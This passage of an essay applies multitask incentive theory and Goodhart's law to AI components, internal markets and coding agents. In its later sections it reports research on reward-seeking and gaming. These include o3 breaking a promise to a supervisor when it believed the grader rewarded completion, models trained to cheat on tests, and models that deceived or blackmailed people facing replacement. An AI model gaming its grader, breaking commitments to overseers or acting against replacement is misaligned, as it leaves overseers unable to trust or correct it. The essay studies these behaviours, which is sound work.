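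The paper's assumptions imply that coverage falls, but not that distortion grows. The proof cites Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls, but that proposition shows only that some value is lost whenever coverage is incomplete. The table shows how much is lost with 100 equally valuable tasks, square-root returns and score weights equal to the tasks' true values.

| Tasks measured | Value lost if λ = 0.5 | Value lost if λ = 0.9 |
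|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 90 | 1.2% | 4% |
| 50 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 23% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

As coverage falls, the loss first rises and then shrinks. Distortion comes from treating tasks differently, and the agent treats nearly all tasks alike when the evaluation covers very few. At λ = 0.5, a single measured task takes about 4 per cent of the budget instead of 1, so the other 99 lose very little. When nothing is measured, every weight is (1 − λ)wᵢ and the agent divides its budget ideally. Wang and Huang's definitions exclude a coverage of exactly zero, but for any fixed λ below 1 the loss approaches zero as coverage does.

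At λ = 0.9 the fall comes much later, because a single measured task takes half the budget. An agent that responds strongly to its score can therefore do serious damage at any coverage likely in practice.

Their conclusion does hold if the score's total weight stays the same while fewer tasks share it. At λ = 0.5, the loss is then 11 per cent with 50 tasks measured, 45 per cent with 10 and 80 per cent with one. The total weight could stay the same if a training method rescales every score to a standard size, or if a component's whole budget depends on its score no matter how little the score covers. The conclusion also holds at λ = 1, where an agent with one measured task out of 100 works only on that task and loses 90 per cent of the value. So whether measuring fewer tasks makes neglect worse depends on incentive strength, which Proposition 2 leaves out.

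Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score cannot help, because it covers only one dimension of quality and leaves the rest uncontrolled. But one score can depend on many tasks. If it adds up all 100 tasks at their true values, the agent again divides its budget ideally, and the score has no distortion in Baker's terms. An overall score fails if it gives tasks the wrong weights or omits some of them, and it may well do both.

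*reward-lens* (2026) applies this claim in a software library for inspecting reward models, the programs that score an AI system's outputs during training. Its distortion index compares each dimension's coverage with that of the best-covered one, so equally poor coverage everywhere counts as no distortion, as it should in this model. For agents with tools, however, the library multiplies the index by a factor that grows with the number of tools, reaching about 6.6 for ten, and caps the result. The documentation describes the factor as a heuristic. The model doesn't support treating it as a prediction, because it gives no reason to expect distortion to grow with the number of tools unless the weight on the score also grows.

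### Fixed budgets and default effort

The bottom row of the table is equivalent to a fixed wage. The score has no effect, so the agent allocates its whole budget according to its remaining concern for the principal's goal. In Wang and Huang's model, no partial evaluation can improve on this, because the agent always spends its full budget and would spend it well without being evaluated. An evaluation is worth having only for reasons outside the model, for example because it originally gave the agent some concern for the goal.

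An agent could copy the fixed wage by giving each of its components a budget that does not depend on the component's score. This should work for a component that has real default effort or one that, like the home contractor, divides its work as asked. Much ordinary software does what its instructions specify within the time and memory it gets, and never responds to a score.

By contrast, a component that has learned everything it does from its score will keep putting all 10 units into the measured task even after its budget is fixed, because fixing the budget only removes the competition for resources. If the score also stops affecting its training, nothing would make the component get worse immediately or take up the unmeasured task.

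Reserving part of the budget is a stronger measure. Suppose the house-builder lets the stair component spend only 5 of its 10 units on the stairs and reserves the other 5 for checking how they fit the house. In the two-task example, a component that cares only about its score produces a value of 3.16 without this restriction. With it, the value rises to 4.47, the best possible, if the component uses the reserved units well, but falls to 2.24 if it wastes them. The restriction guarantees that there is time for the unmeasured task, but not that the component will use it well.

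The best remedy depends on what the component would do without a score. If it would make some effort by default, a score that covers only a few tasks can be worse than none. If it would make no effort, adding each task to the score increases the value achieved. With 100 equal tasks, that value rises from 10 per cent of the maximum when one task is measured to 71 per cent when 50 are. Corts disagreed with Holmstrom and Milgrom about how to group tasks for much the same reason. A component shaped only by a search over scores is probably like Corts's employees, who do nothing without a reward. Such a component is the most likely to neglect unmeasured goals, and weak incentives do the least to prevent that neglect.

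### Where neglect fits among Goodhart failures

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can break its link with the goal. Each has a counterpart in how the house-builder chooses stairs.

In a regressional failure, part of the winning design's score comes from measurement error, so the stairs are not as good as they look. This happens with any imperfect measure. Neglect is different because even if the stair score were perfectly accurate, the highest-scoring staircase could still block the kitchen door.

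Neglect through selection is an extremal failure, in which strong selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Ordinary stair designs differ mainly in how much care went into them, and the careful ones have better stairs and fit the house better. The very best designs already use all the available space and money, so among them, better stairs leave less for the rest of the house. The correlation between the quality of the stairs and their fit with the house is therefore positive overall but negative among the best designs.

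In a causal failure, whoever relies on the measure makes a change that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose well-planned houses tend to have wide stairs because good planning leaves room for them. If the house-builder orders wide stairs everywhere, it gets wide stairs without the planning.

An adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals. Some agents anticipate how the measure will affect later choices and act accordingly. Demski and Garrabrant worry about a component that performs well only so that the search will keep it, and that behaves differently once testing ends. In other cases, which Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, the incentive changes what the agent pursues. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

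Manheim and Garrabrant write an agent's goal under an incentive as its original goal plus the measure, the same form as Wang and Huang's weights. In the usual cobra effect, the agent games the measure by finding another way to move it, as the cobra breeders did. In a version Manheim and Garrabrant call non-causal, the agent's pressure on the measure produces an extremal failure. This version best describes a rewarded component that takes resources away from an unmeasured task.

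Neglect is therefore mostly an extremal failure, whether a search picks out the component or a reward directs it. *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal failures may not show under weak optimisation, so a designer might not detect neglect there. A house-builder that compares ten stair designs may find that better stairs tend to come with better houses, and so get no warning of what will happen when it compares ten thousand.

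## The case that components need not behave like employees

Neglecting fit does less harm when a house-builder searches through fewer designs. If the correlation between score and fit is −0.5, the highest-scoring of ten stair designs fits the house 0.8 standard deviations worse than a random one, compared with 1.9 for the highest-scoring of 10,000. The argument that components will neglect what isn't measured therefore depends partly on how strongly they optimize their scores, and some critics doubt that they need to optimize very strongly.

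### Subgoals with limits

In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's essay *Subsystem Alignment*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned what he saw as its assumption that the parts of an agent have long-term goals. An agent could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. When Shah writes a post, he aims to write a good one and doesn't think about how it serves his other goals. Yet he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence. This may be because doing so would be a new strategy, which he would judge by his overall goals, or because the subgoal has a time limit. Unlike an employee, the part of Shah that writes the post doesn't need goals that extend beyond it.

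Keeping to normal strategies protects well against extremal failures, which arise only among unusual designs. Shah can judge an unusual strategy by his overall goals because he has them in mind, but the stair component is too simple to represent the whole goal, so another part of the house-builder would have to detect unusual designs and check them.

A component can also neglect things without having any lasting aims. The component that takes the maze robot out of the left-hand room has one short job and a few possible moves, yet it still chooses the door that makes the whole trip longer. Its limits hold the added length to two moves. Shah's suggestion therefore addresses the fear that components will fight for control better than the fear that they will neglect things.

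A search may also fail to produce a component with a limited aim. In the same discussion, Garrabrant considers a component that forms the agent's beliefs. If it aimed only to make beliefs match the world, it could succeed by making the world more predictable, which might mean destroying anything surprising. A more sensible aim would be to find beliefs that match the world better than any slightly different beliefs would. But components with either aim behave alike on small problems, so a search that tests only small problems might keep the wrong one. Garrabrant calls this story "pretty unrealistic". He thinks a badly designed agent is much more likely to go off in a random direction than to fail because one part became too powerful and pursued exactly what its programmers specified.

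### Narrow outputs

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models at work, pointed out that engineers often work with scores that don't quite match the real goals, and that the trouble this causes is usually easy to limit. A model can affect the world only through its output, which engineers can restrict from outside. One of nostalgebraist's models just chooses which of several items to show a user. Even a superhuman intelligence in its place could do little harm if it had only the same output.

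David Manheim, who wrote with Garrabrant about the varieties of Goodhart's law, replied that the essay assumes the whole agent cannot give its full goal to the component. He argued that a component without the full goal cannot reliably pursue that goal, however simple or clever the component is. Manheim also disagreed that engineers have most Goodhart problems under control. In his view, they can allow for the luck in a winning score only once they have defined the goal well, mistakes about causes remain until somebody finds the correct model, and adversarial failures are much worse.

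Both can be right. A narrow output limits how much harm a component can do, while Manheim's point is about whether it will do the right thing within those limits. An engineer could fix the stairwell's position in advance so that no drawing from the stair component can block the kitchen door. This works because the engineer thought of the door. If nobody thought about how steep the stairs should be for an elderly owner, neither the score nor the restriction will protect the owner.

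A system with narrow outputs can also have large effects. A recommendation system that chooses five items out of twenty has 15,504 possible outputs, and it may make such a choice many times a day for each user. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the loss depends on how far the attributes missing from the score can fall. Narrow outputs are therefore a good safeguard when they stop those attributes from falling far. This is easier to ensure for a single choice than for the combined effect of millions.

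### Selection on the whole agent

Selection on results does not require the foresight of an engineer who restricts outputs and so has to anticipate what needs protecting. If whole agents survive or fail according to their actual performance, those whose components follow bad scores should gradually disappear.

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a fast inner process, which learns from a convenient score that may be wrong, and a slow outer process, which judges the results by what matters. In 2018, for example, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play a team game of capture the flag. Within each game, the agents learned from points for events such as capturing flags. Points came often enough for the agents to learn quickly, but an agent could collect many of them alone while its team lost. After each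 set of matches, the researchers therefore judged the agents by their victories and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Some alterations changed how much internal reward an agent received for different events, so the process could correct the inner scores as well as the play. Branwen argues that if an inner score leads agents into a trap, the outer process will "eventually recover".

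Learning from wins and losses alone may take a long time, because each result provides at most one bit of information about all the decisions that led to it. Branwen describes a program by Andrej Karpathy that learned the video game Pong by treating every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad. It needed about 200,000 games to become slightly better than the built-in opponent. Evolutionary methods, which don't trace results back to decisions, need 3 to 10 times as much experience as methods that do.

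Selection corrects neglect most slowly when the neglect does little damage. Suppose that one whole agent in 1,000 has a good inner score, and that such agents leave 10 per cent more copies in each round than the rest. The ratio of their number to that of the others then grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, and they make up half the population after about 73 rounds. If the advantage is only 1 per cent, this takes nearly 700 rounds. Selection cannot correct a single house-builder that has no rivals and no copies.

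Selection also requires accurate copying. Branwen points out that companies vary and go bankrupt but cannot reproduce themselves, since a new division may have none of its parent's strengths. Even bankruptcy can be slow. The American retailer Sears, for example, took decades to fail. Similarly, a school district can close a bad school much more easily than it can copy a good one.

The outer result must also reflect whatever the components are neglecting. Winning is the whole point of capture the flag, so victories are a perfect test. If the house-builder's survival depends on sales, selection will probably eliminate blocked kitchen doors, because buyers notice them, but it will do much less to prevent a fault that appears ten years later. If a district closed the schools with the lowest test scores, selection could favour schools that neglected curiosity.

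### Buying and selling control

An internal market can connect components to the whole agent's results more quickly by making each one pay for the chance to act. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces this idea to a system John Holland described in 1985, in which simple rules bid for the right to post messages. Eric Baum developed it further in the 1990s.

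Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a version called Hayek. Its components are short computer programs, each with its own stock of money. Control passes between them in a series of auctions:

- Each component simulates what it would do next and estimates the value of the resulting state. It bids this amount, or all its money if it has less.
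- The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner.
- The new winner acts, collects any reward from the world, and later receives the next winner's bid.

A component profits when its reward and the next bid together exceed what it paid. Rich components create altered copies of themselves, and a component disappears if its money falls below its starting capital.

Baum and Durdanovic's system, Hayek, follows three rules: everything of value always belongs to some component, sales are voluntary, and trades neither create nor destroy money. Under these rules, if components make only profitable trades, a new component can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the whole system. When Baum and Durdanovic let money appear from nowhere, the components learned to exploit that instead of solving the problems. With the rules in place, Hayek learned to solve almost all random puzzles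 that required copying a stack of 200 coloured blocks. Competing methods could copy stacks of at most eight blocks.

A market like this can correct the maze robot's choice of door. Suppose reaching the goal pays 20 and each move costs 1. The component that takes over at the upper door needs 2 moves, so it can bid up to 18. At the lower door it needs 6 moves and can bid up to 14.

| Door | Moves to reach it | Next component's bid | Earnings before paying for control |
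|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Lower | 3 | 14 | 11 |

The first component now does better by taking the upper door, which is also best for the whole trip. In Dietterich's version the programmer had to work out a penalty for each door, but here the bids make that unnecessary.

This assumes that the next component bids what the position is worth, whereas a component with no competitors could offer almost nothing. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this in two ways. They use an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and they give every component a clone with the same abilities, so that the top two bids should be equal. Leaving out any discount for delay, a winning component's profit is

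r + b − p,

where r is its reward from the world, b is the next winning bid, and p is the price it paid for control. Chang and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for every component to bid the total reward that would follow from its action if the whole agent acted as well as possible afterwards. With those bids, the whole agent follows the best possible policy.

Other equilibria can give control to a component that values it less. Suppose there are no clones, and control is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. In an experiment with a reward at the far end of a row of positions, Chang and colleagues found that markets without clones failed to learn the best route. Markets with clones also failed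 when sellers received more than buyers paid, because the component for moving away from the reward then outbid the one for moving towards it.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Baum's market with language models. Each component had its own instructions and could do only part of the job, such as using one of four research tools. On a test of financial research, the market scored 52.5 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent with all the tools. Selection seems to have contributed more than prices. Without auctions the average was still 48 per cent, but it fell to 26 per cent when the researchers stopped replacing failed components with amended versions. In mathematics, the headline figure of 57 per cent came from the best run. The average was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent scored by a single unrestricted agent.

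### What prices leave out

When trades neither create nor destroy money, every payment between components is income for one and a cost for another. If we add up the profits along a chain of T components, the payments cancel and leave

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T − p₁,

where p₁ is what the first component paid for control. All the money the components earn therefore comes from the world's rewards. Trading can give each component a share that reflects its contribution to those rewards, but it cannot make a component earn more for something the rewards omit.

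Suppose the robot would do 3 units of damage by crossing a pale carpet beyond the upper door. If the final payment ignores the damage, the bids are still 18 and 14, and the robot takes the upper door, for a true value of 10 instead of the 11 available through the lower door. If the payment includes the damage, the bid at the upper door falls to 15. The first component would then earn only 10 there, compared with 11 at the lower door, so it chooses the lower door. The market passes the final payment back correctly in both cases, and the robot takes the worse door in the first case because that payment leaves out the damage.

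The same is true when components trade several goods and the final buyers set the prices. In the market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose, a component can value an input by estimating how much one more unit would change each of its outputs, multiplying each change by that output's price, and adding the results. Suppose an hour of drawing improves the stairs by 2 units but makes the kitchen 1 unit harder to reach. If buyers pay 5 per unit of stair quality and 4 per unit of access, the hour is worth 2 × 5 − 4 = 6. If no buyer bids for access, its price is zero and the hour appears to be worth 10. Components earlier in the chain will make the same mistake, because their prices come from the same buyers.

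An internal market can therefore stop components from neglecting goals that the whole agent's payoff includes, but it may increase neglect of goals that the payoff leaves out. Components in these markets keep the full gain from anything that raises the payoff. They are like a teacher whose bonus equals the full value of the measured work, and such a bonus can be worse than a fixed wage. Hayek also taxes components slightly for every instruction they execute, so a component that did useful work without payment would be slightly poorer than a rival that skipped it. Over time, this would tend to remove the default effort that weak incentives are meant to protect.

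Collusion can prevent a market from serving even the payoff it measures. In the market Qi and colleagues analyse, a component that regularly bids more than it can earn will go broke, but a group of components can support one another. Payments within the group cancel out, so the group goes broke only if it loses money overall in its dealings with outsiders. Otherwise it can survive, and may even become a monopoly.

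### One agent with changing goals

A mind may have a single planning process that works on one goal at a time while other goals compete for its attention, rather than containing a society. Shah's example fits this picture, since the same person writes the post and later answers the emails, with the same knowledge and abilities. The goals might interrupt one another, but they could not scheme against one another, because scheming would require the planner they share.

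If this is right, there is no separate component to mislead the rest of the mind, so one source of gaming disappears. A planner that switches between goals can still neglect some of them, because it resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher even more closely than a market of components does.

The planner's rule for switching between goals is then important. Suppose it gives the next hour to whichever goal has recently shown the most progress. Every new drawing shows progress on the stairs, but nobody knows how pleasant the house is until someone moves in, so the goal of making it pleasant may never get an hour. Giving every goal a regular turn would prevent this, provided the planner uses the time well. A single planner also has an advantage over separate components, because it can still redraw the stairs when it turns to the kitchen, as long as the builders haven't started on them.

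### When incentive language applies

A score counts as an incentive for a component only if the component's behaviour depends on that score and the component has alternatives. The dependence can work through planning, training or selection, so the component doesn't need to want anything. One test is to change the score, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes, either immediately or after more training. A sorting routine fails this test if it sorts the same way whatever score it gets. A component that can produce only one output also fails. A less obvious case is a weight in a neural network trained by backpropagation, which adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single overall error. As Chang and colleagues point out, these weights do not have independent objectives. If the network neglects something, the incentive to examine is the one acting on the whole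 network.

Even when a component meets both conditions, the economics may not fit it well. Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if it cannot see which one the agent takes. A designer who searches through thousands of components does not know every action open to them. The designer can use a model to work out what happens if a harmful shortcut exists, but not to find out whether one does. The models also rarely cover an agent more capable than its principal, which is the situation Demski and Garrabrant worry about when one subsystem outgrows the subsystem that judges it.

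Manheim raised another difficulty in the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's essay: principal-agent models assume the principal can express its goal as a good metric. This is only partly true of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Nobody needs to observe the benefit B, but the principal still has to know how much each kind of effort adds to B to choose the best rate. A designer who cannot say how much kitchen access is worth compared with better stairs cannot calculate how strongly to reward the stairs.

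In other respects, components are easier to manage than employees. A designer doesn't need a court to enforce a contract with a component, and can often rewrite the component, copy it or restore an earlier version. To measure displacement directly, the designer can run identical copies on the same job, vary only the weight on the score, and have someone inspect the work that the score leaves out. Hong and colleagues had to hire secret inspectors to measure displacement among factory workers, and they could not start every worker from exactly the same state. Components' work still has to be inspected, so the method works only for goals that somebody can measure at least occasionally.

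## What AI systems, brains and self-measuring people show

Software is a good place to look for neglect of unmeasured work, because people can inspect much of what a score leaves out as well as what it covers. Automated tests check whether a program produces the right results, but they reveal little about whether its code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. The project's maintainers routinely judge these qualities when they decide which changes to accept. If an AI system trained to pass tests behaves like a teacher who earns a bonus for students' test scores, its code should pass the tests but fall short of the maintainers' standards.

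An agent may do badly on an unmeasured task because it lacks the skill or because nothing has ever led it to try, so maintainers' disappointment would not prove that a reward had drawn effort away. To find such displacement, researchers have to compare the unmeasured work under a strong incentive with the same work under a weak one.

### Code that passes its tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed tests it had not been shown in 38 per cent of runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work. The table gives the share of submissions with each kind of fault.

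| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

METR roughly estimated that even the submissions that passed would have taken a person 26 minutes to repair. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the whole task.

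The submissions that passed the tests were at least as well documented as those that failed, which is evidence against the agent having passed tests at the expense of documentation. But only four submissions passed, so a single one moves each figure for that group by 25 percentage points. Some tasks may also have been easier both to pass and to document, which would hide a trade-off.

METR (2026) ran a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults from open-source projects in which each repair is graded by tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of those, so METR scaled the AI results to that standard. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with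 the maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

Some of these rejections have nothing to do with neglect. In some cases the code did not fix the fault or broke something else, and the tests missed errors they were meant to catch. Poor style and disregard for a project's conventions come closer to neglect, since the tests do not try to cover them. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, because those written to check one particular change may reject other valid solutions and make an agent look worse than it is. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid repair for only 1 of 27 faults.

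METR also compared how fast the two measures improved. Test scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval, but this estimate is uncertain. When METR included only the models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Quality did not decline as test scores rose, as it would have under displacement. The step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, mostly improved code quality. Quality seems to have lagged at first and then partly caught up. But successive models differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one change in training.

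### Lack of skill or lack of reward

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the problems. The simplest way to check whether an agent has a skill is to ask for the missing work, since an agent that writes good documentation when asked already knew how to do it.

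That check does not show why the agent left out the documentation. METR's 2025 report raises the possibility that the cause is how models are trained. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, often scoring models on results that a program can check. This training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, so models might become better at checkable work than at other work. That would explain a gap between the two, but the other work need not have got worse, since training could improve checkable work and leave the rest unchanged.

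Newer benchmarks grade quality directly. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, describes its own benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. The criteria cover correctness, style, scope and the quality of the agent's own tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and neighbouring code contains the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

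| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the models that Cognition lists, loses more than half the marks on the new version. The tasks also got harder, with model solutions for version 2.0 changing 89 per cent more lines of code on average, so the drop in scores between versions does not measure neglect. Comparing the table's rows for Kimi K3 and SWE-2 is more useful. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), so the two rows show one model before and after more training on rewards. The score rose by 5.8 points on the older version and by 6.2 on the newer one. If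 the extra training had made the model skimp on unstated requirements, the gain should have been smaller on the version that stresses them.

This is still far from a clean test. Both scores mix correctness with quality, so gains in correctness could hide worse style. Among the eight models Cognition lists, SWE-2 ranked third on the older version but sixth on the newer one. Its training may have suited the older test, or it may handle large tasks less well. Also, if Cognition rewarded readable code during training, readability was a measured task, and the multitask model gives no reason to expect it to suffer.

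The coding results also concern whole models, with the developer as principal. They show what an AI system does when its score covers only part of a job, but no component of the network had its own score.

### Siding with the grader

How much an agent neglects unmeasured work should also depend on how strongly it responds to its score compared with the goal the score stands for. Wang and Huang call this weight λ. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) estimated something close to λ at four points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

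A model that follows its grader, the program that scores its answers, usually behaves just like one that follows its users, because the grader mostly rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while in the other the preferences are swapped. Both copies then wrote code, and the difference between them showed whose preference they followed.

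The design uses documents because a model that met such odd preferences in its instructions might disbelieve them, or might recognise a test and give the answer it expected the testers to want. The documents describe more than the grader's preference because a helpful model could otherwise reasonably assume that users shared it. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

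On average across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to everything in the documents. The trend was clear on short programming problems but weak or uncertain on some other evaluations, including a set of more realistic exercises.

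In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
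| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model was more likely to break a promise if it believed that the grader rewarded completion. This belief roughly doubled the odds early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. Both sets of documents made the early version of the model more honest than before, perhaps because so much of their text was about honesty.

Models that have learned to cheat on tests also respond more to the grader. OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat shifted by 86. In Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

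These results are good evidence that training on a score can raise λ, but they do not measure neglect. In the invented documents, the grader rewards something that another party opposes, whereas a school test does not penalize curiosity. A more direct test of neglect would teach one copy of a model that the grader checks documentation and another copy that it does not, then compare the documentation they write.

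Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, identified internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that represents the grader. When researchers steered the model against this activity, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This activity therefore connects the score to behaviour, but it is not a component in the sense used here because it does no separate job and is not rewarded separately.

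### Teams of language models

The most literal example of an agent with components is a system in which one language model assigns subtasks to others and combines their reports. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the supervising model is in much the same position as an employer who cannot see the staff at work.

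Rauba and colleagues conclude that some information relevant to the task will stay hidden from the supervisor. Each sub-agent has its own instructions and tools, and the supervisor does not automatically receive the material it reads or the reasoning it produces. Showing the supervisor everything would be difficult, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If ten sub-agents each read as much as the supervisor can hold, the supervisor can hold at most a tenth of that material at any moment. It could go through the rest in turn, but models tend to lose information in long texts. Models also cannot yet interpret the calculations inside one another.

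They consider the objection that better technology will let supervisors see everything. They reply that seeing a model's internal states would not reliably reveal its intentions, and that there would be little reason to delegate if checking took no effort. The second point is stronger, because a supervisor that followed every step of every subtask would save very little by delegating.

Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that hidden information is harmless if the sub-agents share the supervisor's goal and report truthfully. To show that goals can diverge, they cite experiments in which language models deceived or blackmailed people, for example when the models faced replacement. Those experiments set a model against humans in simulated situations, so they do not show that sub-agents work against a supervising model. Rauba and colleagues report no measurements of their own to support their argument.

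Even a sub-agent with no secret aim will neglect sources nobody checks if its training or survival depends only on those somebody checks.

The remedies that Rauba and colleagues borrow from economics also need care when there are several tasks. In their example, a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. The miner finds either $500 or $2,000 worth of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. But this miner has only one task. If the job also included propping up the tunnel, and nobody inspected the props, the same bonus could lead the miner to produce more gold but leave the tunnel weaker.

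Unlike the mine owner, a supervising model can pick a few sub-agents at random and read everything they did, as a school district might observe one lesson in fifty. This would discourage neglect of anything the supervisor can recognise on reading, if the sub-agents' behaviour responds to the chance of a check.

The two experiments with several models described earlier, one on a market of language models and one on a set of components trained on an overall score, do not settle whether neglect occurs. Both evaluated the whole system on the kind of result its components were working towards, so neither could detect neglect of anything else. There is therefore less direct evidence about these systems than about the other cases, although they are the most literal example of an agent with components.

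### Rationing in the brain

*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) uses economic theory to model the brain as two systems with three sources of conflict. One system has information that the other lacks, the two differ in how far ahead they look, and one is drawn to some rewards more strongly than their value warrants. When hidden information is combined with short-sightedness, the best rule for the uninformed system is to let the person consume more only in return for more work. When it is combined with the excessive pull of rewards, the best rule is to cap consumption.

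*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Carrillo, Brocas and Alonso, 2011; journal version 2014) applies the same approach to a person doing several things at once. In the model, a coordinator divides limited resources, which give neurons the energy to fire, between brain systems. Each system has information about how much its own task needs, but the coordinator does not. The best rule is to cap each system's resources and lower that cap as the other system requests more.

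For example, suppose a driver is also holding a conversation and the coordinator has 10 units to share. If the request for the driving system is 3, the cap on the conversation system might be 7. If the road becomes difficult and the driving request rises to 6, the cap might fall to 4. Each system receives the amount requested for it, up to its cap, so a system that needs more than its cap gains nothing from a larger request.

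Under this rule, people should perform simple tasks flawlessly and do worse as tasks get harder. The shares should also change slowly, so a system that recently needed a lot keeps receiving a lot.

These models are less like the teacher's problem than they seem. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the principal cannot see how an agent divides its effort, while in Carrillo and colleagues' model the coordinator cannot see how much a system needs. Each brain system has only one task, so it never chooses between measured and unmeasured work. If a system gets less than it needs, that is because its task is hard and resources are scarce. Both brain papers derive the best rule for the kind of brain they assume. They build on findings from neuroscience and suggest a mechanism that real neurons could carry out, but the derivation does not show that brains follow the rule.

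They do offer an example of control without scoring. The coordinator limits what its components can take and never grades their results, much as the house-builder can reserve half of a budget for checking how the stairs fit.

### People who keep score

A person collecting points or counting steps is a single agent with a measured goal and several unmeasured ones. Nobody else needs to offer a reward, and there are no separate components to deceive.

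In a 2003 experiment, Christopher Hsee and colleagues offered people a choice between a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. Most chose the shorter task. For another group, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100. They could exchange the points only for ice cream, 60 for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. Most of this group chose the longer task, although most people in both groups preferred vanilla.

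The points made the extra minute seem worthwhile, since it earned 40 points and each of the first six had earned only 10. Many people therefore worked longer for an ice cream they liked less, even though they knew what they could exchange the points for and nobody had hidden anything from them. The experiment shows that a score can influence a choice one person makes alone, but participants did not have to divide effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. It also lasted only minutes, and the experimenters supplied the points.

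Research on self-tracking comes closer to the classroom pattern. In 2016 the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin reported six experiments on people who measured activities such as walking and reading. Measuring an activity led people to do more of it but enjoy it less, and could make them less inclined to continue. Etkin's explanation is that attention to output makes a pleasant activity feel like work.

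Here a measured result rises and an unmeasured one falls within one person, with no pay or employer involved. But enjoyment is a result of the walk, not a second task that competes with walking for effort, so the finding is closer to the lost interest in Deci's puzzle experiments than to the class discussions a teacher drops. It suggests that measuring an activity can weaken the motive for doing it even without a reward, so a district that published test scores but paid no bonus might still do some of this damage.

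### Value capture and its critics

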